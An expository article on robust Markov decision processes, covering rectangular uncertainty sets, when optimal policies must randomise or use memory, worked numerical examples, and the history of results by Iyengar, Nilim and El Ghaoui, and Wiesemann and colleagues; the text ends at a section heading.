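# Robust Markov decision processes: why the best policy may need memory and randomness, and why it is NP-hard to compute

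## What is a robust Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of someone making a series of decisions in a system that responds partly by chance. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing an inventory, where tomorrow's stock depends on both today's order and customer demand. The decision maker in an ordinary MDP knows the probability of every possible response. In a robust MDP, they know only a set of candidate probabilities, and they judge each plan by how it would do under the worst candidate.

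Every ordinary MDP has a simple best plan that a computer can find quickly. In a robust MDP, the best plan may need memory and randomness, and finding it may be intractable.

### The ordinary model

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the decision maker sees the current state s and picks an action a. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the decision maker collects a reward r(s, a, s′). The table of these probabilities, with one row for each pair of state and action, is called the transition kernel P, or the model. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

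A policy π is a complete rule for choosing actions. Its return under the kernel P is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation also covers the random choice of starting state, if there is one.

Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses an example with three states: Start, Good and Bad. Good gives a reward of 1, the other two give 0, and both Good and Bad lead directly back to Start. From Start, action a₁ leads to Good with probability p and to Bad with probability 1 − p; action a₂ swaps the two probabilities. If the decision maker plays a₁ with probability x on every visit to Start, the probability of moving to Good is q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and the return from Start is γq/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. For p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the return is 3.32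 for always playing a₁, 1.42 for always playing a₂, and 2.37 for tossing a fair coin on each visit to choose between them.

Some papers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. The two problems are equivalent because a cost of 5 is a reward of −5. With costs, the worst kernel for a policy is the one with the highest cost. From here on, the decision maker maximises rewards, and results about costs are converted by flipping the sign.

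### Four classes of policy

Policies differ in what information they use to choose an action. A history-dependent policy can use every state and action so far, while a Markovian policy can use only the current state and the time step. A stationary policy can use only the current state, so its rule is the same at every step. All three kinds of policy may randomise, but a stationary deterministic policy assigns one fixed action to each state. Each of these four classes contains the next.

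Some types of policy are harder to carry out than others. A stationary deterministic policy is a table with one entry per state. A history-dependent policy may need a separate instruction for every possible past, and with three states and two actions there can be about 181 million pasts by step 10. Randomised policies can also be hard to justify. Grand-Clément gives the example of healthcare, where somebody would have to explain to practitioners why treatments were chosen partly at random.

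Ordinary MDPs spare everyone this trouble. Write v(s) for the highest return achievable from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The right-hand side involves the current state and nothing else about the past, and randomising over actions only averages their values, which can never beat the largest of them. So a policy that takes a maximising action in each state is optimal, and it is stationary and deterministic. (It is not always the only optimal policy. When two actions tie, any mixture of them does equally well.)

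A policy with a long memory cannot do better. Suppose it runs for one step from state s and the decision maker then receives a final reward v(s′), where s′ is the next state. By the Bellman equation, the total is at most v(s). Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of steps, and as that number grows, discounting shrinks the final reward towards zero. The argument works from any starting state, so the same policy is best for every starting distribution over states. Such a policy is called uniformly optimal.

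It is also easy to compute. The values v(s) solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The objective is to minimise the sum of the v(s), subject to v(s) being at least the bracketed sum above for every action a. The program has one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair, and standard solvers handle it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

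### When the kernel is uncertain

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities P are known. In practice they have to be estimated from data, and the best policy for the estimate can perform poorly under the true probabilities. Wiesemann's slides *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* illustrate this with the cart-pole task, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The ordinary method kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run, but only 4.68 seconds when the probabilities contained estimation errors. Under the same errors, a robust policy kept it up for 15.76 seconds, more than three times as long as the ordinary method but less than half the time achieved without errors.

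The robust approach begins with an uncertainty set 𝒰, a set of kernels that the decision maker assumes to contain the true one. It might hold every kernel whose entries all lie within some margin ε of the estimates, or just a short list of rival models. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest return it gets from any kernel in 𝒰, and the robust problem is to find a policy that makes this number as high as possible:

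max over π of ( min over P in 𝒰 of R(π, P) ).

If the true kernel is in 𝒰, the policy's actual return cannot fall below its worst-case return. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) used this to obtain a statistical guarantee. They built 𝒰 from observed transitions as a confidence region that contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, say 95%, so the worst-case return is a lower bound on the actual return with at least that confidence.

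The minimum is commonly described as the move of an opponent called nature. The opponent need not represent anyone hostile, but it makes clear who commits to what and in what order, which matters here. The decision maker first commits to a whole policy, including what it prescribes after every possible history. Nature then picks one kernel from 𝒰, knowing the policy, and keeps that kernel for the whole of play. Since nature chooses before play starts, it knows the probabilities with which the policy randomises but not how the draws will come out.

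In the three-state example, the return depends on who moves first. Suppose p can be any number between 0 and 1, γ is still 0.9, and, for now, the decision maker considers only the two deterministic rules. If the decision maker commits to a₁ first, nature sets p = 0, every trip from Start ends in Bad, and the return is 0. If they commit to a₂ first, nature sets p = 1 and the return is again 0. If nature commits to p first, the decision maker can pick whichever action leads to Good at least half the time, for a return of at least 2.37.

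In this model, called static nature, a history-dependent policy can respond to what happens during play, but nature cannot change its kernel once it has chosen one. If nature can instead choose a new kernel at each step (dynamic nature), the problem is different and sometimes has a different answer.

A robust MDP poses two computational tasks. Policy evaluation finds the worst-case return of a given policy, and policy optimisation finds the best policy. In an ordinary MDP, evaluating a stationary policy means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. In a robust MDP, it means searching over a set of kernels, which is usually infinite. The return involves products of the probabilities of successive moves, so in general it is not a convex function of the kernel, and the usual guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply. Even if every state offers only one action, so that there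 is only one policy and nothing to optimise, the worst case of that policy still has to be found.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

How hard these tasks are depends mostly on whether nature's choices for some states and actions constrain its choices for others. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently of the others. It is s-rectangular if nature can choose independently for each state, although its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

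A small example from the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, covers every case. State 0 has two actions. Action a leads to state 1 with probability x and otherwise stays in state 0. Action b leads to state 1 with probability y and otherwise to state 2. State 2 has one action, which leads to state 0 with probability z and otherwise stays in state 2. The process never leaves state 1.

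| What nature may choose | Kind of set |
|---|---|
| x, y and z, each anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 | sa-rectangular |
| x from 0.1 to 0.4, with y = 2x; z from 0.1 to 0.9 | s-rectangular, but not sa-rectangular |
| x from 0.1 to 0.4, with y = 2x and z = x | neither |

In the last row of the table, a single unknown number governs two states, so the set is not s-rectangular. A set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every kernel formed by taking the rows for some states from one of its kernels and the rows for the other states from another. Here, x = 0.1 gives one permitted kernel and x = 0.4 gives another. Combining the first kernel's rows for state 0 with the second's rows for state 2 gives x = 0.1 and z = 0.4, which violates z = x. The same test applied to state-action pairs shows that the set in the middle row is not sa-rectangular, because combining x = 0.1 with y = 0.8 violates y = 2x.

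An uncertainty set built from data can be sa-rectangular, s-rectangular or neither. A separate margin of error around each estimated row gives an sa-rectangular set. Wiesemann's slides treat an s-rectangular case, in which each state has its own limit on total error and nature can divide that error among the state's actions. A single limit for the whole table typically gives a set that is neither, because error used in one state leaves less for the others.

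Rectangularity is useful because a version of the Bellman equation still holds under it, but it is often unrealistic. If the unknown quantity is how well a drug works, that quantity affects patients at every stage of an illness. A rectangular set lets nature make the drug strong at one stage and useless at another, though perhaps no drug could behave that way.

### NP-hardness and reductions

Many negative results about robust MDPs show that a problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a network of one-way links has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed round trip is quick, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every network that has one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem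 in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

The standard way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, a fast procedure that translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. For policy evaluation, the yes-or-no question is whether a policy's worst-case return is at most some number c, and a reduction from Hamiltonian cycles would turn each network into a robust MDP and a value of c. Translating robust MDPs into a hard problem would not show that they are hard, since easy problems can also be translated into hard ones. NP-hardness applies to a whole family of instances, many of which may be easy.

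### Origins

Robust Markov decision processes were studied before they had that name. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treated unknown transition probabilities as a game. It gave worst-case and best-case versions of policy iteration, an algorithm that alternately evaluates a policy and improves it. According to Grand-Clément, its sets of possible transition probabilities were what are now called sa-rectangular.

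Research on robust MDPs grew rapidly in the mid-2000s, beginning with two papers written at about the same time. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, began by observing that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, borrowed the term "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider and proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs carry over under this condition. When the sets of possible transition probabilities were built from confidence regions, the extra computation was modest. Iyengar gave Nilim and El Ghaoui priority for this finding but complained that they had missed the importance of rectangularity. Iyengar also warned that rectangularity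 is not always an appropriate assumption.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named s-rectangular sets in 2013, though Le Tallec had already studied them in a thesis as "state-rectangular" sets. They proved that without rectangularity the best policy may have to depend on past states and actions.

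## When is a stationary deterministic policy enough?

If the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and closed, a robust MDP, like an ordinary one, has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. No other policy has a higher worst-case return, even if it randomises or remembers the past. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, which ensures that a worst kernel exists.

### A choice with one step

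Suppose a decision maker chooses once between actions A and B, and earns 1 on reaching a good state and 0 otherwise. Action A reaches the good state with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and action B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Nature picks the two probabilities independently. The robust choice is B, because it guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while A guarantees only 0.4. Using the midpoints as estimates would instead favor A, with 0.65 against 0.55.

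Mixing the two does not help. If the policy plays A with probability x, its worst-case return is 0.4x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.1x, which is highest at x = 0. The pair (0.4, 0.5) is a worst reply for every x because nature can lower both probabilities at once.

It also doesn't matter who moves first. If nature commits to its two numbers first, the decision maker can get at least 0.5 by taking B, and nature can hold them to exactly 0.5 by committing to (0.4, 0.5). The order did matter in the earlier example with Start, Good and Bad, because a single number p set the odds for both actions.

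### Nature's own decision problem

With many steps, nature's worst reply is harder to find. A row that costs the decision maker something now may lead to states where they do well later. But once the decision maker has fixed a stationary policy π, nature faces a problem of a familiar kind, which Grand-Clément sets out as an MDP with nature as the player:

- The states are the same as before.
- In state s, nature's move is to choose one row for each action a, taken from the set 𝒰(s, a) of rows permitted for that pair.
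- The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy plays a in s.
- Nature's reward is minus the reward that the decision maker expects from the step.

A kernel in the uncertainty set is then exactly a stationary deterministic policy for nature. This correspondence depends on rectangularity, because a player in an MDP can choose an action in one state without restricting their choice in another, and nature has the same freedom only if its rows for different states do not constrain each other. An s-rectangular set is enough for this. Nature usually has infinitely many moves, but ordinary MDP theory still applies when the sets of moves are closed and bounded and the rewards and probabilities vary continuously with the move.

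So everything known about ordinary MDPs now applies to nature. It has a best policy that is stationary and deterministic, and that policy is best from every starting state. In other words, a single kernel is the worst one for π wherever play begins. The worst-case values of π are the only solution of the equation

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · min over p in 𝒰(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ],

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′. Because the set is sa-rectangular, the minimum sits inside the sum over actions: nature minimises separately for each one.

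### The robust Bellman operator

To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, replace the average over actions with a maximum. The robust Bellman operator T turns any list of values v, one for each state, into a new list:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒰(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

The number (Tv)(s) is the most the decision maker can guarantee from state s if play lasts one more step and then ends with a reward of γv(s′). If every set 𝒰(s, a) contains a single row, (Tv)(s) is the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation.

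The operator T is a contraction, which means that applying it to two lists v and w brings them closer together. Suppose matching entries of v and w differ by at most d. For a fixed action and a fixed row p, replacing w with v changes the sum by at most γd, since the rewards stay the same and the entries of p add up to 1. The row that is worst under w therefore gives at most γd more under v, and the worst row under v gives no more than that. So the minimum under v exceeds the minimum under w by at most γd, and swapping v and w gives the same bound in the other direction. The guaranteed value of each action then changes by at most γd, and so does the largest of these values, so matching entries of Tv and Tw differ by at most γd.

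It follows that T has exactly one fixed point, a list v* with Tv* = v*. There cannot be two, because T brings any two different lists closer together but leaves fixed points unchanged. A fixed point exists because applying T repeatedly to any starting list produces changes that are each at most γ times the one before, so the lists converge to a fixed point. This procedure is called robust value iteration, and after t rounds its error is at most γᵗ times the initial error.

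In the example with Start, Good and Bad, let A and B be the two actions at Start, each leading to Good with a probability in the same range as before. The discount factor is again 0.9. If all values start at zero, the value of Start in the first four rounds is 0, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.81. The values converge to v* = 2.37 for Start, 3.13 for Good and 2.13 for Bad, and after 100 rounds the error is below 0.0001. B is the maximising action at Start in every round except the first, where A and B tie.

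The contraction proof did not use rectangularity, and Grand-Clément points out that the robust Bellman operator has a unique fixed point for any closed uncertainty set. Without rectangularity, however, the fixed point v* can be lower than the best worst-case return, because T lets nature choose a combination of rows that no single kernel in the set contains.

### Why neither randomness nor memory helps

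The fixed point is the best worst-case return because one policy guarantees v* and one kernel prevents any policy from getting more.

To prove the guarantee, let π* take, in each state, an action that maximises the right-hand side at v*. Then v* solves the evaluation equation for π*. That equation has only one solution, so v* is the worst-case value of π*, which is stationary and deterministic.

To prove the upper bound, we choose for every pair (s, a) a row that attains the minimum, again with v* on the right-hand side, and let P̃ be the kernel with these rows. The uncertainty set contains P̃ because it is sa-rectangular. By construction, v* solves the Bellman equation of the ordinary MDP with kernel P̃, so no policy can get more than v* under P̃, even if it uses memory or randomness. A policy's worst-case return is at most its return under P̃, so no policy can have a worst-case return above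 v*.

The two halves together show that max-min equals min-max, because the decision maker can guarantee v* when moving first and can get no more than v* when moving second. They also show that π* is uniformly optimal, since the argument does not depend on the starting state.

P̃ is not the worst kernel for every policy. Sending the decision maker to state X instead of state Y hurts only if X is worse, which depends on what the policy does in X and Y. But P̃ does not depend on how the policy mixes actions within a state. Given the values of the next states, each action has its own guaranteed value, and the value of a mixture is the average of these, which cannot exceed the largest.

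It is more surprising that memory does not help. Nature is static, so a policy could try A a few times, estimate its true probability, and switch to A for good if the results look promising. If A's probability is 0.9, always playing it returns 4.26, far above the 2.37 that B guarantees. But the worst-case return depends only on the worst kernel. When nature sets the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.5, a single trial of A on the first visit to Start lowers the return from 2.37 to 2.28, and the policy learns nothing useful from it.

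Stationary deterministic policies are optimal here for the worst-case return even against a static nature, because P̃ is one fixed kernel and a static nature can commit to it. Grand-Clément also proves this result. Iyengar wrote in a remark that stationary policies are not optimal against a static nature and that the decision maker should instead use a "universal policy", a term from Thomas Cover's work on investment strategies that learn as they go. The remark is wrong for the worst-case return but would make sense under a different criterion, such as regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one for the true kernel. A policy that never tries A has a large regret if A turns out to be good.

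### What the argument needs from the uncertainty set

The uncertainty set need not be convex, meaning that it need not contain every average of its members, because the argument never averages two kernels. For example, if action A's probability could only be 0.4 or 0.9, B would still be the robust choice, with a guarantee of 0.5.

A finite list of rows for each state-action pair is therefore fine, but a finite list of whole kernels usually is not. If each of ten pairs has two candidate rows, an sa-rectangular set contains all 1,024 combinations, while a multi-model MDP with two candidate kernels contains only two of them and may well leave out P̃.

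An example that Iyengar adapts from Epstein and Schneider shows that the extra combinations can contradict known facts. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first learns whether it is green, and later learns its colour. Suppose the share of blue balls, which affects both steps, lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of "not green" is 0.43 if the share is 0.1, and the probability of red, given "not green", is 0.4 if the share is 0.5. A rectangular set must allow both probabilities at once, so it includes a model in which the probability of drawing red is about 17%, although it is known to be one third.

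### The turn-based game

Turning the robust MDP into a turn-based game also shows why a deterministic policy suffices. Suilen and colleagues describe the construction, which adds a new state for every state-action pair. In state s the decision maker picks an action a, and play moves to the state (s, a). Nature, which has seen the action, then picks a row from 𝒰(s, a). Chance draws the next state from that row, and the discount factor applies once per full round.

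The value of (s, a) is a minimum over rows and the value of s is a maximum over actions, so the game's equations are the robust Bellman equation. This is a perfect-information stochastic game, in which each player has an optimal strategy that is stationary and deterministic. The decision maker gains nothing by randomising, because nature chooses the row after seeing the action.

This game has the same value as the original problem with static nature, even though nature can now reply to each action and pick a different row on each visit. Replying to actions gives nature no advantage because the row for (s, a) is used only when the decision maker takes a in s, so an sa-rectangular kernel already specifies a reply to every action. Changing rows between visits doesn't help nature against a stationary policy, because its best reply is to pick the same row every time.

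Randomizing over actions can help if the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state, because a single kernel may then not include the worst case for every action.

### Who proved what

Iyengar worked mainly with dynamic nature. For problems with finitely many steps, he proved that deterministic Markovian policies are enough, even when the state space is countably infinite. The proof works backwards from the last step. Because nature's current choice does not limit its later ones, the minimum over all its choices splits into a minimum over the current row and a minimum over its later choices. For discounted problems with infinitely many steps, he proved that the robust Bellman operator is a contraction and that its fixed point is the optimal value. Stationary deterministic policies can come as close to that value as desired, and if there are finitely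 many actions, one of these policies attains it.

Iyengar also proved that a stationary policy has the same worst-case return against static and dynamic nature. He credited Satia's 1968 thesis with an earlier version of the results for finitely many states and actions, under the extra assumption of convex sets.

Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that max-min equals min-max when states and actions are finite, a result they called perfect duality. They deduced that a robust version of dynamic programming solves the problem. Iyengar had criticised their 2002 technical report because its recursion needed convex sets and they hadn't proved that it gave the true worst-case value. Their 2005 article allows sets that are not convex.

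### What the guarantee costs

Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the decision maker chooses when to stop and collect a reward. The problems had 100 or 200 states and 10 or 20 steps, and the uncertainty sets were confidence regions around estimated rows. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's return under the estimated kernel was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar called these results preliminary and suggested that the loss was modest because the two policies differed in only a few states.

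Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann argue in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that sa-rectangular sets often make policies overly conservative. These sets let nature choose the worst transition probabilities for every state-action pair at once, even when the estimates are unlikely to be so wrong everywhere. An uncertainty set that limits the total error across the actions of a state excludes many of the cases where all the errors are large together, but the best policy may then have to randomise.

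## Why can the best policy have to randomise?

Randomising over actions can help when one unknown quantity affects several actions in the same state, and whatever makes one of them worse makes another better. It doesn't help when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

The example with Start, Good and Bad has this structure, since a single number p sets the odds for both actions at Start. Either action alone has a worst-case return of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin leads to Good half the time whatever p is, because ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. With γ = 0.9, this policy guarantees a return of 2.37.

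This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses every time, but a player who tosses a coin wins half the time, even against an opponent who knows about the coin. Likewise, nature knows the policy's probabilities but must fix p before the policy draws an action. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) calls this convention "nature first". If nature could see the action before choosing, it would set p = 0 after a₁ and p = 1 after a₂, and the coin would guarantee nothing.

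### Hedging between actions

The conflict between actions can be milder than that. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets in which each state has an error budget that nature divides among the actions. Suppose the decision maker chooses once between action A, with an estimated success probability of 0.65, and action B, with 0.55. Nature can lower the two probabilities by 0.2 in total.

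Always choosing A guarantees 0.45, since nature spends the whole budget there, and always choosing B guarantees 0.35. A fair coin has an estimated success probability of 0.6, and however nature splits its budget, the damage is 0.1. So the coin guarantees 0.5, which beats A, even though half the time it picks an action that looks worse. (If the two estimates differed by more than 0.2, always choosing A would be best.)

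For any one kernel, the value of choosing A with probability x is a straight line in x, because it is a weighted average of the two actions' values. The worst-case value at each x is the lowest of these lines, and the lowest of several lines can peak between x = 0 and x = 1, where the policy randomises. In the sa-rectangular case, a single kernel gives the lowest line for every x, so the worst case is also a straight line and peaks at x = 0 or x = 1.

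The best policy can be deterministic even when the actions in a state share the same unknowns. If an unknown quantity makes all the actions better or worse together, nature picks the worst value. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) treats a model of this sort, in which every row is a weighted average of a few unknown distributions, with known weights. Nature can make all of those distributions bad at the same time, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

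Grand-Clément also shows that if the rows for a state depend linearly on k unknown numbers, some optimal policy mixes at most k + 1 actions in that state. With one unknown, such as p, two actions are enough even if a hundred are available.

### An example with an irrational answer

The best policy may need to choose between actions with unequal probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and a discount factor of ½. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ with probability p, and a₂ leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the process stays in s₀. Once in s₁, it stays there and earns 1 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Moving from s₀ to s₁ by a₂ earns a reward of 1, and every other step from s₀ earns nothing. Nature can choose any p from 0 to 1.

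Let x be the probability that a stationary policy plays a₁ in s₀, and let v be its return from s₀. With probability xp the policy reaches s₁ through a₁, which is worth ½ · 2 = 1. With probability (1 − x)(1 − p) it gets there through a₂, which is worth 1 + ½ · 2 = 2. Otherwise it is back in s₀ one step later, which is worth v/2. Adding these up and solving for v gives

v = 2 [xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p)] / [1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

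For a fixed x, this is a ratio of two linear functions of p. Such a ratio is either constant or moves in one direction only as p grows, so nature can do its worst at p = 0 or p = 1. The worst-case return is therefore

min{ 4(1 − x)/(2 − x), 2x/(1 + x) }.

| Probability x of a₁ | Return if p = 0 | Return if p = 1 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
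| 0.732 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The return at p = 0 falls as x grows and the return at p = 1 rises, so the best x is the point where the two are equal. Equating them gives 4(1 − x)(1 + x) = 2x(2 − x), which simplifies to x² + 2x − 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = √3 − 1, about 0.732, and the worst-case return there is 2 − 2/√3, about 0.845. At this x the return is the same at both ends of the range of p, so it must be constant in between, and the decision maker earns about 0.845 whichever p nature chooses.

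If nature has to move first, its problem mirrors the agent's, because the formula for v stays the same when x and p swap places. Against a given p, always playing a₁ returns 2p/(1 + p), always playing a₂ returns 4(1 − p)/(2 − p), and no policy can beat the better of the two. Nature minimises that maximum by choosing p = √3 − 1, where both actions return 0.845. At any other p, one action returns more than 0.845; at p = 0, for example, always playing a₂ returns 2.

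The choices x = p = √3 − 1 form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. In the ordinary MDP with p = √3 − 1, always playing a₁, always playing a₂ and every mixture of the two are all optimal. This MDP therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, as every ordinary MDP does. But only the mixture with x = √3 − 1 guarantees 0.845 whatever p is, so the best robust policy has to randomise.

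The best x, √3 − 1, is irrational, even though the rewards are 0 and 1, p runs from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is ½. It is also unique, so every optimal stationary policy in this example has an irrational entry. An ordinary MDP with rational inputs always has an optimal stationary policy with rational entries, because it can be solved as a linear program, and a linear program with rational data that has an optimal solution also has a rational one. Grand-Clément compares the irrational policies here to a result in Nash's 1951 paper on finite games, where equilibria can be irrational once there are more than two players.

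In practice this hardly matters, because rounding x to 0.73 lowers the guarantee by less than 0.002. But an exact optimal policy may be impossible to write as a finite table of fractions, so algorithms search for policies within a chosen error of the optimum.

### Why a stationary policy is still enough

The example compared only stationary policies. This is enough under s-rectangularity, because Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that some stationary policy is then optimal among all policies, including those with memory. They also gave an example in which every optimal policy randomises, and showed that a robust form of value iteration approximates the best policy in polynomial time.

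Grand-Clément states the theorem for uncertainty sets that are s-rectangular, closed and convex. For such a set, max-min equals min-max over stationary policies and kernels, and the same stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

The natural tool for proving this is a minimax theorem. Sion's version, which generalises von Neumann's, applies when both players choose from closed and bounded convex sets and the payoff is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. (Slightly weaker conditions are enough.) The return does not satisfy these conditions. Suppose a decision maker can stop at once for a reward of 1, or go on to a second state where the right action is also worth 1, after discounting, and the wrong one is worth 0. A policy that stops at once, but would choose wrongly in the second state, earns 1. So does a policy that goes on and chooses rightly. The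 policy halfway between them stops with probability ½ and, if it goes on, chooses rightly with probability ½, so it earns ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾. A concave function cannot fall below 1 between two points where it equals 1, so the return is not concave in the policy. It can also fail to be convex in nature's kernel.

The way around this is to apply the theorem to one state and one step at a time. Fix a list v of values for the next states. From state s, the decision maker then expects

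Σₐ x(a) Σ pₐ(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ],

where x(a) is the probability of action a, pₐ is the row that nature chooses for it, and the inner sum runs over the next states s′. This is linear in the mixture when the rows are fixed, and linear in the rows when the mixture is fixed. So Sion's theorem applies, and the one-step game has the same value whoever moves first. Let (Tv)(s) be that value. The operator T is a contraction, as in the sa-rectangular case, so it has a unique fixed point v*.

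The rest of the proof is the same as for sa-rectangular sets, except that mixtures of actions replace single actions. The mixtures that guarantee v*(s) in each one-step game form a stationary policy that guarantees v*. In each state, nature also has transition rows that prevent the decision maker from getting more than v*(s). Because the set is s-rectangular, these rows combine into a single permitted kernel, and no policy gets more than v* under that kernel.

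Convexity is essential for the one-step game. If p could only be 0 or 1 in the example with the irrational answer, the best stationary policy would still guarantee 0.845. But the agent could get 1 if nature had to choose p first, and a policy with memory could use this gap to do better than the best stationary policy.

Grand-Clément gives a second proof, which shows directly that an equilibrium exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria. The theorem requires each player's set of best replies to be convex. The stopping example violates this requirement, since two optimal policies average to one that is not optimal. The proof avoids this by counting only replies that are best from every starting state, which excludes the policy that would choose wrongly in the second state.

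### The simultaneous-move game

Game theorists had studied the same structure since 1953, when Shapley introduced stochastic games. In these games, two players' choices in each state determine the payoff and the odds of the next state. An sa-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game in which the decision maker and nature take turns. With a convex s-rectangular set, they move at the same time, so the decision maker picks an action while nature picks the transition probabilities for all the actions in that state.

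*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) defines nature's moves in this game as the extreme points of the uncertainty set, meaning the kernels that are not averages of other kernels in the set. In the example above, these are p = 0 and p = 1. Choosing p = 1 with probability 0.732 and p = 0 otherwise has the same effect as fixing p at 0.732, because the one-step value is linear in the rows. The average is also a permitted kernel, because the set is convex.

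The translation also works in reverse. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) explains that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions gives rise to an s-rectangular robust MDP, in which the second player's randomised choices become nature's choices of rows. Results from one field can therefore be used in the other. For instance, game theorists already knew that simultaneous-move games can have irrational solutions.

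Players in a stochastic game can react to each other's past moves, but static nature cannot. With discounted rewards, this difference does not affect the value, because both players have stationary optimal strategies.

### What it costs to forbid randomness

*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives several reasons why many decision makers prefer not to randomise. Doctors who randomised between treatments could face liability problems, because the law has no framework for such decisions. A self-driving car that acts differently in identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict, and it may fail safety certification that requires reproducible behaviour. Randomising can also be physically impractical, for example when each state is a facility and each action is a layout that is hard to change.

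The guarantee is also open to objection because it is an average over the draws. If p = 0 in the example with Start, Good and Bad, every trip on which the coin picks a₁ ends in Bad. That may be acceptable to someone who makes the trip many times, but a patient who has just drawn a₁ has no guarantee.

But restricting the policy to fixed actions can lower the guaranteed return. A stationary deterministic policy uses only one row in each state, so the links between the rows of different actions no longer restrict nature. Under an s-rectangular set, such a policy has the same worst-case return as under the larger sa-rectangular set that contains every combination of rows. The best such policy is easy to find with ordinary sa-rectangular methods, but it gains nothing from the smaller set. The restriction lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.45 in the error-budget example, and from 0.845 to 0 in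 the example with the irrational answer. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed convex set that is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, some choice of rewards gives every deterministic policy a worst-case return of 0 while an equal mixture of all actions has a positive one.

Forbidding randomness can also turn an easy problem into a hard one. Wu and colleagues study a model in which nature can change only a limited number of the parameters across the whole process, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. When only the rewards are uncertain, an efficient algorithm finds the best randomised policy, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two time periods and a single reward that can change. In that special case, a polynomial-time algorithm can secure any chosen fraction below one fifth of the best deterministic policy's guarantee. With more periods and more changes,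 no polynomial-time algorithm can secure any fixed fraction unless P = NP.

When play may return to the same state, a deterministic policy that changes its action over time can achieve some of the benefit of randomising. In the example with the irrational answer, playing a₁ at the first step and a₂ from then on has a worst-case return of 2√2 − 2, about 0.828, which is 98% of the best possible. This policy is Markovian but not stationary, and it works because static nature has to use the same p at every step. If nature could change p between steps, it would set p = 0 at the first step and p = 1 afterwards, and the return would be 0. Changing the action over time doesn't help with a decision that comes up only once, such as the choice between A and B under an error budget, where only randomising guarantees 0.5.

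## Why can the best policy have to remember the past?

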